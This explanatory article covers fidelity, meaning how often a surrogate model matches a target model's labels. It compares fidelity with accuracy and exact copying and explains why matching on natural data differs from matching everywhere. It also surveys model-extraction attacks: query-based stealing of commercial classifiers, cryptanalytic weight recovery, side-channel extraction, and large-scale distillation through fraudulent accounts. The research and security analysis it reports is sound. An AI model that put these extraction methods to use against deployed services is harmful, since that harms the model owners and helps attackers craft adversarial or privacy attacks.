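# Fidelity and label agreement: measuring how closely a surrogate model matches a target model's predictions

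## What fidelity measures, and how it differs from accuracy and from an exact copy

Fidelity measures how closely one machine-learning model reproduces the answers of another. It is most commonly the percentage of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. Fidelity matters when someone builds a model to imitate an existing one, for instance to avoid paying for a commercial service or to fit a version of a large network on a phone. The original is the *target* and the imitation is the *surrogate*. Security researchers also call the target the victim or the oracle, and the surrogate the extracted or substitute model. People who work on compression call the two models the teacher and the student.

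Most work on fidelity concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list by computing a probability for every class. Given a photograph, an animal classifier might return 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox; these class probabilities always sum to 1. The *argmax* operation picks the class with the highest probability, called the top label, which here is cat. Ties need a convention; Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, take the class that comes first in the list. The full set of probabilities is a *soft label*, and the top class alone is a *hard label*. A hard label discards the probabilities, so with two classes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same class give the same hard label, as Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*.

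A *query* is one input sent to the target, which returns an answer. Queries and their answers are often all that surrogate builders have to work with, since a company that sells access to a model usually lets customers send inputs over the internet but keeps the model's internals private. Building a surrogate from these answers is called *extraction*. *Distillation* means training a surrogate on the target's outputs, usually its soft labels, when the same person often owns both models.

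### The definition

A definition that later papers on extraction have taken over comes from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Write f for the target and g for the surrogate. Then

fidelity = Pr [ S(g(x), f(x)) = 1 ],  with x ∼ D_F

The input distribution D_F determines how often each kind of input appears in the comparison, and x is one input drawn from it. The two models' outputs for x are f(x) and g(x), each a full list of class probabilities. The similarity function S compares the two lists and returns 1 if they count as alike and 0 otherwise. Pr is the probability that S returns 1.

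Jagielski and colleagues worked only with *label agreement*, where S is 1 when argmax g(x) equals argmax f(x) and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the photograph above and the surrogate returns 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Both models rank cat highest, so S is 1, although the surrogate is far less confident.

Whoever measures fidelity has to choose both D_F and S, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Jagielski and colleagues suggest ordinary data for someone who wants the surrogate to share the target's correct predictions and mistakes, and altered data for someone who plans to fool the target. A claim of "95% fidelity" is incomplete unless it states both choices.

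The formula defines fidelity as a probability, which works because S is a yes-or-no rule. If S is graded, and might give 0.8 to two outputs that are close, there is no single event to take the probability of. Fidelity is then an expected value, E[S(g(x), f(x))], the average of S over inputs from D_F. Label agreement is the same under both definitions, because if the top labels match with probability p, the average is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Burger uses a graded measure, the expected squared difference between the two models' probabilities, on which lower values mean closer agreement and 0 means perfect agreement. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same label have a squared difference of 0.23, but label agreement counts them as a full match.

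### From identical weights down to equal accuracy

The most ambitious goal in copying a model, beyond high fidelity, is a surrogate with the same architecture and weights as the target. Jagielski and colleagues dismiss this goal because the outputs of many kinds of network do not contain the information needed to achieve it.

Infinitely many sets of weights can give a neural network the same outputs. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up with a constant, applies a simple function, and passes the result to the next layer through its outgoing weights. The usual function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 2, one outgoing weight of 3 and a constant of 0. For an input of 5, it computes 10 and contributes 30 to the next layer.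 If we multiply the incoming weight by ten and divide the outgoing weight by ten, the neuron computes 100 and still contributes 100 × 0.3 = 30. For a negative input, both versions contribute 0. The same holds for any positive factor, as long as we also multiply the constant by it.

The order of neurons within a layer doesn't affect the output either. The next layer sums the contributions it receives, so two neurons can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the result. A layer of 1,024 neurons has more possible orderings than a 2,600-digit number can express. One can also leave the output unchanged while adding a neuron, either by setting all its outgoing weights to zero or by duplicating an existing neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons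 to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its internal activity on 1,024 training images until a plot of that activity looked like two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. This manipulation preserved only the labels, not the exact outputs, but they could also scramble which inputs the network represents as similar while leaving every output exactly the same.

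Someone who sees only a network's outputs can at best find one of the networks that behave identically to it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that queries are often enough to recover a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and rescaling, though some networks also have equivalents that reordering and rescaling don't produce. In practice, near-exact recovery of weights still works only on small networks, such as those Chen and colleagues attack.

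*Functional equivalence* is the next strictest standard after identical weights. It requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, but the weights can differ. Functional equivalence gives a fidelity of 1 under every input distribution, because the outputs match on any inputs drawn from D_F and any sensible S gives identical outputs the maximum score.

Perfect fidelity does not imply functional equivalence, for two reasons. First, D_F may not include the inputs on which the models differ. Suppose a target decides on loans by a tree of rules, one branch of which applies only to applicants over 100. A surrogate that lacks only that branch still scores 1 if no such applicant occurs in D_F. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, warns of such unobserved branches, and some studies therefore add a comparison on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space.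 Second, S may count different outputs as matching. A surrogate that returns 0.51 wherever the target returns 0.99 has perfect label agreement under every distribution, even though its outputs differ from the target's everywhere. Fidelity implies functional equivalence only if the score is 1 on all distributions, including those that put all their weight on a single input, and S accepts only identical outputs.

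Fidelity under one chosen distribution is thus a much weaker demand than functional equivalence, which for some networks takes exponentially many queries. Weaker still, in the ordering of Jagielski and colleagues, is *task accuracy*, the probability that the surrogate's top label is the true one:

accuracy = Pr [ argmax g(x) = y ],  with (x, y) ∼ D_A

Here y is the true label of x, and D_A is the distribution of inputs and true labels for the task. The formula does not include the target f. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) explain that fidelity compares the surrogate's labels with the target's, while accuracy compares them with the ground truth. Accuracy is the easiest of these goals because the surrogate need not repeat the target's mistakes. But a surrogate can have very high accuracy and rather low fidelity, so accuracy is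 not simply a weaker form of fidelity.

### Ten inputs, two surrogates

The table gives the true labels of ten photographs together with the top labels from a target and from two surrogates.

| Photograph | True label | Target | Accurate surrogate | Faithful surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | dog |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | cat | dog |
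| 5 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 7 | dog | fox | dog | fox |
| 8 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 9 | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| 10 | fox | dog | cat | dog |
| Correct | | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Same as target | | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The accurate surrogate outperforms the target at the target's own task, which makes it a poor copy. It loses fidelity on photographs 4 and 7 because it labels them correctly and the target does not. On photograph 10 both are wrong, but they give different labels, so this does not count as agreement. The faithful surrogate repeats all three of the target's mistakes. Its one additional mistake, on photograph 2, lowers both its accuracy and its fidelity by a point.

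This conflict arises whenever the target makes errors. When the target is right, a surrogate that gives the same label matches both the truth and the target. When the target is wrong, the surrogate can match the true label or the target's label, but not both. So if the target is right on a share *a* of a set of inputs, the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity on the whole set can add up to at most 2*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + *a*, and both can be 1 only if the target makes no errors. In the table, *a* is 0.7, so the maximum is 1.7. A classifier that is always right would have an accuracy of 1 and a fidelity of 0.7, while a perfect copy of the target would have an accuracy of 0.7 and a fidelity of 1.

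When the target is right, a surrogate that matches it is also right, and one that doesn't match it is wrong. A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can therefore differ by no more than the target's error rate, so they are nearly equal when the target is very accurate. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier of house-number photographs whose accuracy was 97.36%. With 250 queries, their surrogate reached 95.82% accuracy and 96.38% fidelity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the target was 95.75% accurate, and a surrogate built with 4,000 queries reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. In both cases, the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity differed by less than one percentage point.

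The difference between fidelity and accuracy is clear in older, less accurate models. Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used queries to turn neural networks into small, readable decision trees and reported both accuracy and fidelity on test examples not used to train the networks.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
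|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

The promoter tree is more accurate than the heart disease tree but is clearly a worse copy of its network. Both tasks have two classes, so when a tree and its network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore work out how many of the network's mistakes each tree repeats. On promoters, the two models disagree on 14.3% of examples and the network's accuracy is 3.0 points higher, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Since the network errs on 9.4% of examples, the tree repeats roughly four in ten of its mistakes, and someone who wanted to know where the network goes wrong would learn little from it. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about nine in ten.

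Accuracy and fidelity can move in opposite directions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a surrogate of identical design. The surrogate was at first more accurate than the target, which is possible only for an imperfect copy. As they added synthetic images to the distillation data, it agreed with the target more often but became less accurate. When they instead used an ensemble of three networks as the target, from which a single network had more to learn, agreement rose again and accuracy rose slightly with it. Accuracy and fidelity also seem to be only loosely related in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a distilled model's performance and how closely its responses resemble the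 target's.

### Who needs the number

Disputes over model theft are currently the most visible use of fidelity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. Anthropic adds that distillation itself is legitimate and that leading laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The thief may not care about fidelity. In *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue that someone who only wants to stop paying for a service wants accuracy, and would gladly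 take a copy that corrects the original's errors. Fidelity matters more to whoever has to judge the suspect model, because a competitor can reach high accuracy through honest work.

Attackers who want to exploit the target itself need fidelity. They develop their attacks on the surrogate, where they can inspect the weights and run unlimited tests. Some look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to err. Others use membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Both attacks depend on the surrogate behaving as the target does, including its mistakes. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built surrogates for commercial image-recognition services. For one of these services, a filter for explicit images, they reached 95.1% fidelity with about 1,800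 queries, at a cost of $2.16. Adversarial examples made on their surrogates also fooled the target more often than those from earlier methods, by a margin of 26%.

An engineer who compresses a model may need more than accuracy, because people also choose a target for other properties. Stanton and colleagues mention robustness and well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning, for example, that the model is right about 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 80%. A surrogate that has only learned the task well may not inherit either property, so a loss of fidelity can matter even when the surrogate is more accurate than the target. Label agreement is a rather blunt check here because it ignores the probabilities.

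A surrogate needs the highest fidelity when it is used to explain or audit another model. Craven and Shavlik's trees are used this way, as are the simple local models with which Burger approximates a complex one around a single input. Because the explanation is about the target, the surrogate should reproduce the target's errors and spurious associations, and one that leaves them out will mislead the auditor. The same problem now arises when outsiders study an open language model in the hope of understanding one whose weights are private. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how closely the models' confidence in "yes" or "no" tracked each other, and how closely the models agreed on which sentences of the prompt had driven that confidence. For every pair of models, agreement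 about the sentences was lower than agreement in confidence, so an auditor who has checked only that an open model gives the same answers as a closed one does not yet know whether it does so for the same reasons.

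## Why a surrogate can match on natural data without matching everywhere

An image classifier accepts any grid of pixel values, including grids that look like television static. A functionally equivalent surrogate has to match the target on all of them, but a surrogate with high fidelity on photographs can give any answer on static. Jagielski and colleagues argue that high fidelity on natural data is much easier to reach than functional equivalence, because natural data tend to concentrate on a low-dimensional manifold, a thin sheet within the space of all inputs. They neither prove nor test this. The claim about data has decent but indirect support. Their inference about surrogates is true in simple cases but has exceptions.

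### How many dimensions natural images have

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify a position on it. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, natural images of a given kind lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. The dimension of this manifold is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data. It is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still look natural, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the thickness of its strokes.

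*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial but repeats two observations in its favour. Small changes in brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another, and randomly chosen pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. The second observation shows only that natural images are rare, and they could be rare without forming a manifold.

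Their measurements are better evidence. On a line, doubling the radius around a data point roughly doubles the number of other data points within it. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2^d. The distances between neighbours therefore carry information about d. If T_j is the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, the estimate at x is

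d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹,  with j running from 1 to k − 1

In many dimensions the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates over all images in a dataset, using between 3 and 20 neighbours, and got higher estimates with more neighbours.

| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
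|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial dog pictures from an image generator. The generator turns 128 numbers into a picture, and they fixed all but ten of these numbers, so the set of pictures could have at most ten dimensions. The estimates were around 10. The method therefore works on complicated images that lie on a manifold, but this doesn't show that real photographs lie on one, and the researchers say they cannot be sure of it.

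The estimated dimension also depends on the estimator. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. The eighth was also the furthest off on photographs of a sculpted face, where it gave 26. The true figure is probably 3, because only the lighting and the two coordinates of the camera position varied. Some estimates for MNIST are lower. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a network that compressed each digit to five numbers and could still reconstruct it accurately. The exact figure hardly matters for fidelity, since even 85 is far below 784, the number of pixels in each image.

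A surrogate needs fewer labelled examples to learn the boundary between classes when the data has low intrinsic dimension. In theory, the number of examples needed to learn a reasonably regular boundary grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension but does not depend on the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues tested this on generated images of two dog breeds. When they raised the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 at a fixed image size, their classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error. When they fixed the intrinsic dimension and enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, the number of training images needed barely changed. These classifiers learned the true breeds rather than a target's labels, but a surrogate's task is much the same unless the target's boundary is far more irregular than the true one.

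### Perfect agreement on the data, near chance elsewhere

Suppose the target is a linear classifier on 784-dimensional inputs, and every natural input lies in a ten-dimensional subspace V. The target has a weight vector w and labels each input x by the sign of w·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights. The vector w is the sum of a part w_V inside V and a part w_⊥ perpendicular to V. On a natural input, w_⊥·x is 0, so w·x equals w_V·x. A linear surrogate whose weight vector v has the same part inside V therefore gives the target's label on every natural input, whatever the part of v perpendicular to V is.

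Now draw each of the 784 input values independently from a standard normal distribution. These Gaussian inputs favour no direction. Whether w·x and v·x have different signs depends only on where x points within the plane that contains w and v, and every direction in this plane is equally likely. The signs differ in two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between the two weight vectors. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

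agreement = 1 − θ/π

Suppose also that the target's weights are spread evenly over all directions, so that V holds 10/784 of their squared length. If the surrogate's remaining weights are zero, v is simply w_V, and

cos θ = |w_V| / |w| = √(10/784) ≈ 0.113

This gives an angle of 83.5° and an agreement of 1 − 83.5/180, or about 54%. If the remaining weights are random and as large as the target's, cos θ averages 10/784, or about 0.013. Agreement is then about 50%, the level expected by chance, and varies by about a percentage point between random draws. Both surrogates have a fidelity of 1 on natural data.

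Ordinary training produces surrogates like these. Gradient descent changes a linear model's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If all of those inputs lie in V, the component of the weights perpendicular to V keeps its initial value, whether zero or random. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses the same fact for networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights also keep their initial values in directions perpendicular to the data. Extra natural queries cannot fix this in the linear example, because the target's outputs on them do not depend on w_⊥. The surrogate builder would have to query inputs outside V.

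Disagreement can begin very close to the data. For a natural input x, the target's score w·x typically has a size of about |w_V||x|/√10. Moving x a distance s along w_⊥ changes the score by s|w_⊥|. With evenly spread weights, this change equals the score's typical size when s is |x|/√774, so a shift of about 3.6% of the input's length is typically enough to flip the target's label. The same shift leaves the score of the surrogate with zero weights outside V unchanged. Melamed and colleagues prove that a small step away from the data subspace also changes the label in their networks, assuming that the data lie exactly in the subspace and that training changes only the first layer. An attacker who wants to fool the target with slightly altered photographs can therefore get little help from a surrogate that matches the target on every unaltered photograph.

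Real images do not fit into a flat subspace as neatly as in this example. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 account for 95%. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216. These numbers exceed the intrinsic dimensions above because a flat subspace needs extra directions to contain a curved manifold. Ignoring the remaining 10% of the variance can reduce agreement. If it contributes 10% of the variance of w·x, and w·x is normally distributed around zero, a surrogate that ignores it agrees with the target on 1 − arccos(√0.9)/π of the data, or about 90%. The loss would be smaller if most images were far from the target's decision boundary. Still, data that lie only near a manifold support a weaker conclusion about agreement than data that lie exactly on it.

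### Networks that are hard to copy exactly

Jagielski and colleagues do prove that some networks are extremely hard to copy exactly. Their example is a network whose output is zero except in one small box. It takes three neurons to build a tent function, which is positive only between two values a and b. With m as the midpoint,

t(x) = (2/(b − a)) · [ ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b) ]

This function rises from 0 at a to 1 at m, then falls back to 0 at b. The network applies a separate tent to each of k input values and outputs

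f(x) = ReLU( t₁(x₁) + … + t_k(x_k) − (k − 1) )

No tent exceeds 1, so the sum exceeds k − 1 only if all k tents are positive. Each of the k values must therefore lie in its own interval, and together these intervals form the box. At its centre the output is 1. (The paper prints a factor of 1/(b − a), with which each tent would peak at ½ and the network would be zero everywhere for k of 2 or more. The factor of 2 repairs the construction.)

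If each input value has p possible levels, each interval can be narrow enough to contain a single level. There are then p^k possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. In the worst case, finding the right box takes about p^k queries, even if the target returns its exact numerical output.

An ordinary pixel has 256 levels. With k = 3, the output is non-zero only if three particular pixels have three particular values, and the search can take 256³ queries, or about 16.8 million. But a surrogate that outputs zero everywhere is wrong on only one in 16.8 million uniformly random inputs. If we count zero and non-zero as two labels, its fidelity on uniform inputs is 99.999994%. A test on 10,000 such inputs would have a 99.94% chance of finding no disagreement. The same surrogate would score 0 on a distribution that falls entirely inside the box. So this theorem is an obstacle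 to high fidelity only if the inputs that matter are the ones that are hard to find.

Even someone who has the weights of both networks may be unable to tell whether they are equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many famously difficult problems quickly, and nobody knows of one. The proof uses one of those problems, *subset sum*, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to T. One network always outputs zero. The other takes a selection as its input, with a 1 for each number chosen and a 0 for each number left out. It adds up the chosen numbers and applies a tent-shaped function that is positive only if the total is T. The networks are therefore equivalent exactly when no selection adds up to T. For the list 3, 5, 9 and a T of 14, they differ on the input (0,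 1, 1), because 5 + 9 = 14. For a T of 13, they are equivalent. A list of three numbers has only eight possible selections, but a list of a hundred has about 10³⁰, so if the networks differed on just one of them, a random sample would almost certainly miss it.

Neither result rules out high fidelity on a chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues also informally restate a 2019 theorem by Das and colleagues that does bear on fidelity. It concerns deep networks with random weights, and surrogates trained by *statistical-query* algorithms, such as gradient descent, which use the training data only through noisy averages. The number of examples these algorithms need grows exponentially with the depth of the target. If each extra layer doubled the number, twenty more layers would multiply it by about a million. Trained networks seem to be much easier to match, since a few thousand queries were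 enough for about 94% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect difficulty with arbitrary deep networks, but we can infer little from it about the classifiers people actually use.

### Recovering the weights without natural data

A surrogate builder can avoid the limits of training by working out the target's weights directly. Weight recovery uses the target's outputs on individual, specially constructed inputs instead of averages over a dataset, so it doesn't need natural data and the theorem about statistical queries doesn't apply to it. If it succeeds, the surrogate matches the target on all inputs, both photographs and inputs off the manifold.

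Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with two layers of weights, one into the hidden neurons and one out of them. For networks of 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with their targets on all 10,000 MNIST test images. At 100,000 parameters, fidelity was 99.98%, or two disagreements. The number of queries rose from about 150,000 for the smallest network to 1.2 million for the largest. Copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers with fewer than 200,000 parameters also agreed with their targets on every test image, although the smallest of these targets classified only 29.2% of the images correctly. The target's accuracy makes no difference to this method, which reproduces the target's predictions whether or not they are correct.

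Small errors in recovering a network can make the copy much worse. On one network with 128 hidden neurons, a few badly estimated weights led to further errors, and the copy agreed with the target on only 80% of test images. Jagielski and colleagues raised agreement to 99.75% by keeping most of the recovered first layer and training the rest. Foerster and colleagues deliberately reversed the signs of some neurons in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers. Reversing one neuron in the second layer lowered test accuracy relative to the original network to 0.945. Reversing five lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.68, and reversing 28 lowered it to 0.268. A nearly complete recovery can therefore be a worse copy than an ordinary trained surrogate.

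The early method also required the target's raw numerical outputs at high precision, which a commercial service has little reason to provide. Even with such outputs, deep networks were hard to recover for years. Foerster and colleagues found that networks trained on real images were harder to recover than the ones trained on random data in earlier work. In one narrow network with eight hidden layers, they recovered only six of the sixteen neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier recoveries reached three layers at most, and extends the approach to deeper networks.

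Recovery from top labels alone first succeeded in 2024, when Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, copied untrained networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on 99.98% to 100% of a million random inputs. However, the networks had only two to four hidden neurons, and nearly all their parameters came from very wide inputs. A faster method followed in 2025, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the recovery, and that finding an input that makes such a neuron inactive becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper gets around part of the problem by using information from later layers.

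By September 2026, recovery from labels alone worked on small trained networks of moderate depth. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. These networks have only about 14,000 parameters, yet each copy took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 Gaussian inputs. Ito and colleagues did not recover neurons that are active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs, which they name as a possible source of the remaining disagreement. A neuron that is inactive on Gaussian inputs could still be active on many real digits, so agreement on test images may differ.

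Larger and more realistic networks remain difficult to extract. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) reached 98.9% agreement or more on small synthetic networks, but only 56.4% and 58.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks, even though they gave their method access to internal values that a real attacker would not have. According to Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper on algebraic extraction, recovery from labels alone is also an open problem for networks with max pooling, a common component of image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

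Physical access to the device makes it feasible to extract larger targets. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it ran the target in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*. They report 93.2% fidelity for a network of 1.7 million parameters and 88.4% for a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier designed for small devices. For a large commercial model reachable only over the internet, the practical method is still to train a surrogate on the target's answers, and the choice of training inputs largely determines where the surrogate will match.

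### Atypical images and random inputs

Some natural inputs are easier to match than others. Jagielski and colleagues trained 90 models on a target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class. They measured typicality in several ways, and by every measure the models agreed with the target more often on typical images. On the two measures that tracked agreement best, nearly all 90 models gave the same label on roughly the more typical half of the images. The disagreements were therefore concentrated among unusual images, which have little effect on average agreement over ordinary test data. Unusual inputs may matter more in practice, because tasks such as membership inference have to work on whatever records the training data contained, including outliers.

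Agreement is often higher on natural data than on random inputs, as the manifold argument might suggest, but not always. When Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates of the same clothing classifier, agreement was 93.4% on test images and 60.2% on uniform inputs. But a study of spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, found the reverse on CIFAR-10, with agreement of 0.244 on test images and 0.654 on random inputs.

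One possible explanation is that the target gives most random inputs the same label. Suppose it labels 65% of them "frog". A surrogate that always answers "frog" then scores 0.65 on random inputs without having learned anything else about the target. On CIFAR-10 test images, where the ten classes are equally common, an accurate target uses each label about a tenth of the time, so the same surrogate scores about 0.1. Even a surrogate that varies its answers can score well on random inputs this way. If each model answers "frog" on 80% of them, independently of the other, both answer "frog" on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of them. The box network is an extreme case, since it gives the same answer on all but one in 16.8 million uniform inputs.

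For the spiking networks, this explanation is only a hypothesis. Ito and colleagues offer some indirect support, noting that even random inputs may produce only a limited set of activity patterns in the later layers of a deep network, which would make repeated labels more likely. But different patterns can lead to the same label, and a few patterns can still lead to several labels, so the number of patterns does not determine how often labels repeat. Counting how often the target gives each label on the random inputs would test the explanation directly.

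## Choosing the inputs on which to compare the two models

The surrogates of the clothing classifier agreed with their target on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of uniform inputs. Both figures are correct. Which one to quote depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, so the conclusion should come before the choice of inputs:

1. State the claim that the score has to support.
2. Name the population of inputs that the claim is about.
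3. Draw a random sample from that population, or from the closest available substitute.
4. Leave out every input that helped to train the surrogate, along with its near-duplicates.

Suppose a hospital compresses an X-ray classifier to run on portable scanners and claims that the small model gives the same labels as the large one. The population is the images these scanners will produce, so even a large archive from the hospital's fixed scanners is a poor substitute. The hospital can't sample future images, but it can draw a random sample of portable-scanner images from the last few months. If any image of a patient was used for distillation, the comparison should exclude all of that patient's images, because two X-rays of the same chest look much alike.

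### Test data and uniform inputs

Most studies compare the models on held-out natural data, usually the test set of a public dataset. These inputs are realistic, and common cases count for more than rare ones, as they do when the target is deployed. But a test set normally comes from the same source as the target's training data, and the inputs people later send to the target may be different.

The main alternative is to draw inputs uniformly, so that every possible input is equally likely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reported both kinds of score. With T as the test set and U as a set of uniform inputs, their two error measures are

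R_test(f, g) = (1/|T|) · Σ d(f(x), g(x)),  with x running over T

R_unif(f, g) = (1/|U|) · Σ d(f(x), g(x)),  with x running over U

The distance d is 0 if the two models' top labels match and 1 if they don't, so 1 − R_test and 1 − R_unif are the label agreement on the test set and on the uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 uniform inputs, which gave stable estimates for their models.

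*SoK* prefers uniform inputs when someone claims to have recovered the target's whole function, because test data can miss entire branches of a decision tree, such as a loan rule for applicants over 100.

But uniform inputs can also miss branches. The table shows gaps in both directions, from Tramèr and colleagues and from *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024).

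| Study | Target | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision tree, spam emails | 87.20% | 100.00% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Decision tree, survey on steak | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Neural network, census records | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Dissanayake and Dutta | Neural networks, census records | 91% | 84% |
| Dissanayake and Dutta | Neural networks, credit card defaults | 89% | 95% |

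The spam surrogate appeared to match its target perfectly on uniform inputs but disagreed with it on about one real email in eight. The target is a decision tree, in which each path of questions ends in a leaf that holds a label. The attack identified each leaf by the label and confidence score that the target returned. The spam tree has 219 leaves but only 78 distinct combinations of label and score, so the attack could mistake two leaves for one and miss the question that separates them. The missed branches evidently fill almost none of the input space but still receive many real emails. For example, a branch might apply only when each of three particular words makes up less than 1% of an email. Most real emails meet all three conditions, but if each word's share is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, only one draw in a million does.

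Uniform sampling also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If income runs from 1 to 100,000 dollars, half of all uniform draws exceed 50,000. If the model takes the logarithm of income instead, only about 6% of uniform draws on that scale correspond to incomes above 50,000. A study that reports agreement on uniformly sampled inputs should therefore report the range and scale of each feature.

A surrogate can even do well on uniform inputs and fail almost completely on real ones. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) extracted a digit classifier in several ways and tested agreement on 4,000 uniform inputs and on real digits. The surrogate with the highest agreement on the uniform inputs had learned from 102,400 synthetic queries and no real digits. It scored 6.3% on the real digits, while a surrogate that started from 100 real digits and used about as many queries in total scored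 95.1%.

The choice of inputs can change which training method appears to produce the surrogate with higher fidelity. Dissanayake and Dutta trained surrogates on *counterfactuals*, which are altered versions of an input that receive a different decision from the target. They compared their training method with an existing one on home loan applications, using six ways of generating the counterfactuals. With 200 queries, their method scored at least as high as the existing one on both test and uniform inputs for five of the six. For the sixth, it scored higher on test data, by 82% to 78%, but lower on uniform inputs, by 78% to 85%.

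The two scores are sometimes close. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extracted random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and measured agreement on a test set and on 3,000 uniform inputs. Across forests of 5 to 100 trees, the two scores never differed by more than two percentage points. But these forests used only five features, each with a limited number of values, so the real records probably covered much of the input space, which they could not do if the inputs were images with thousands of pixels.

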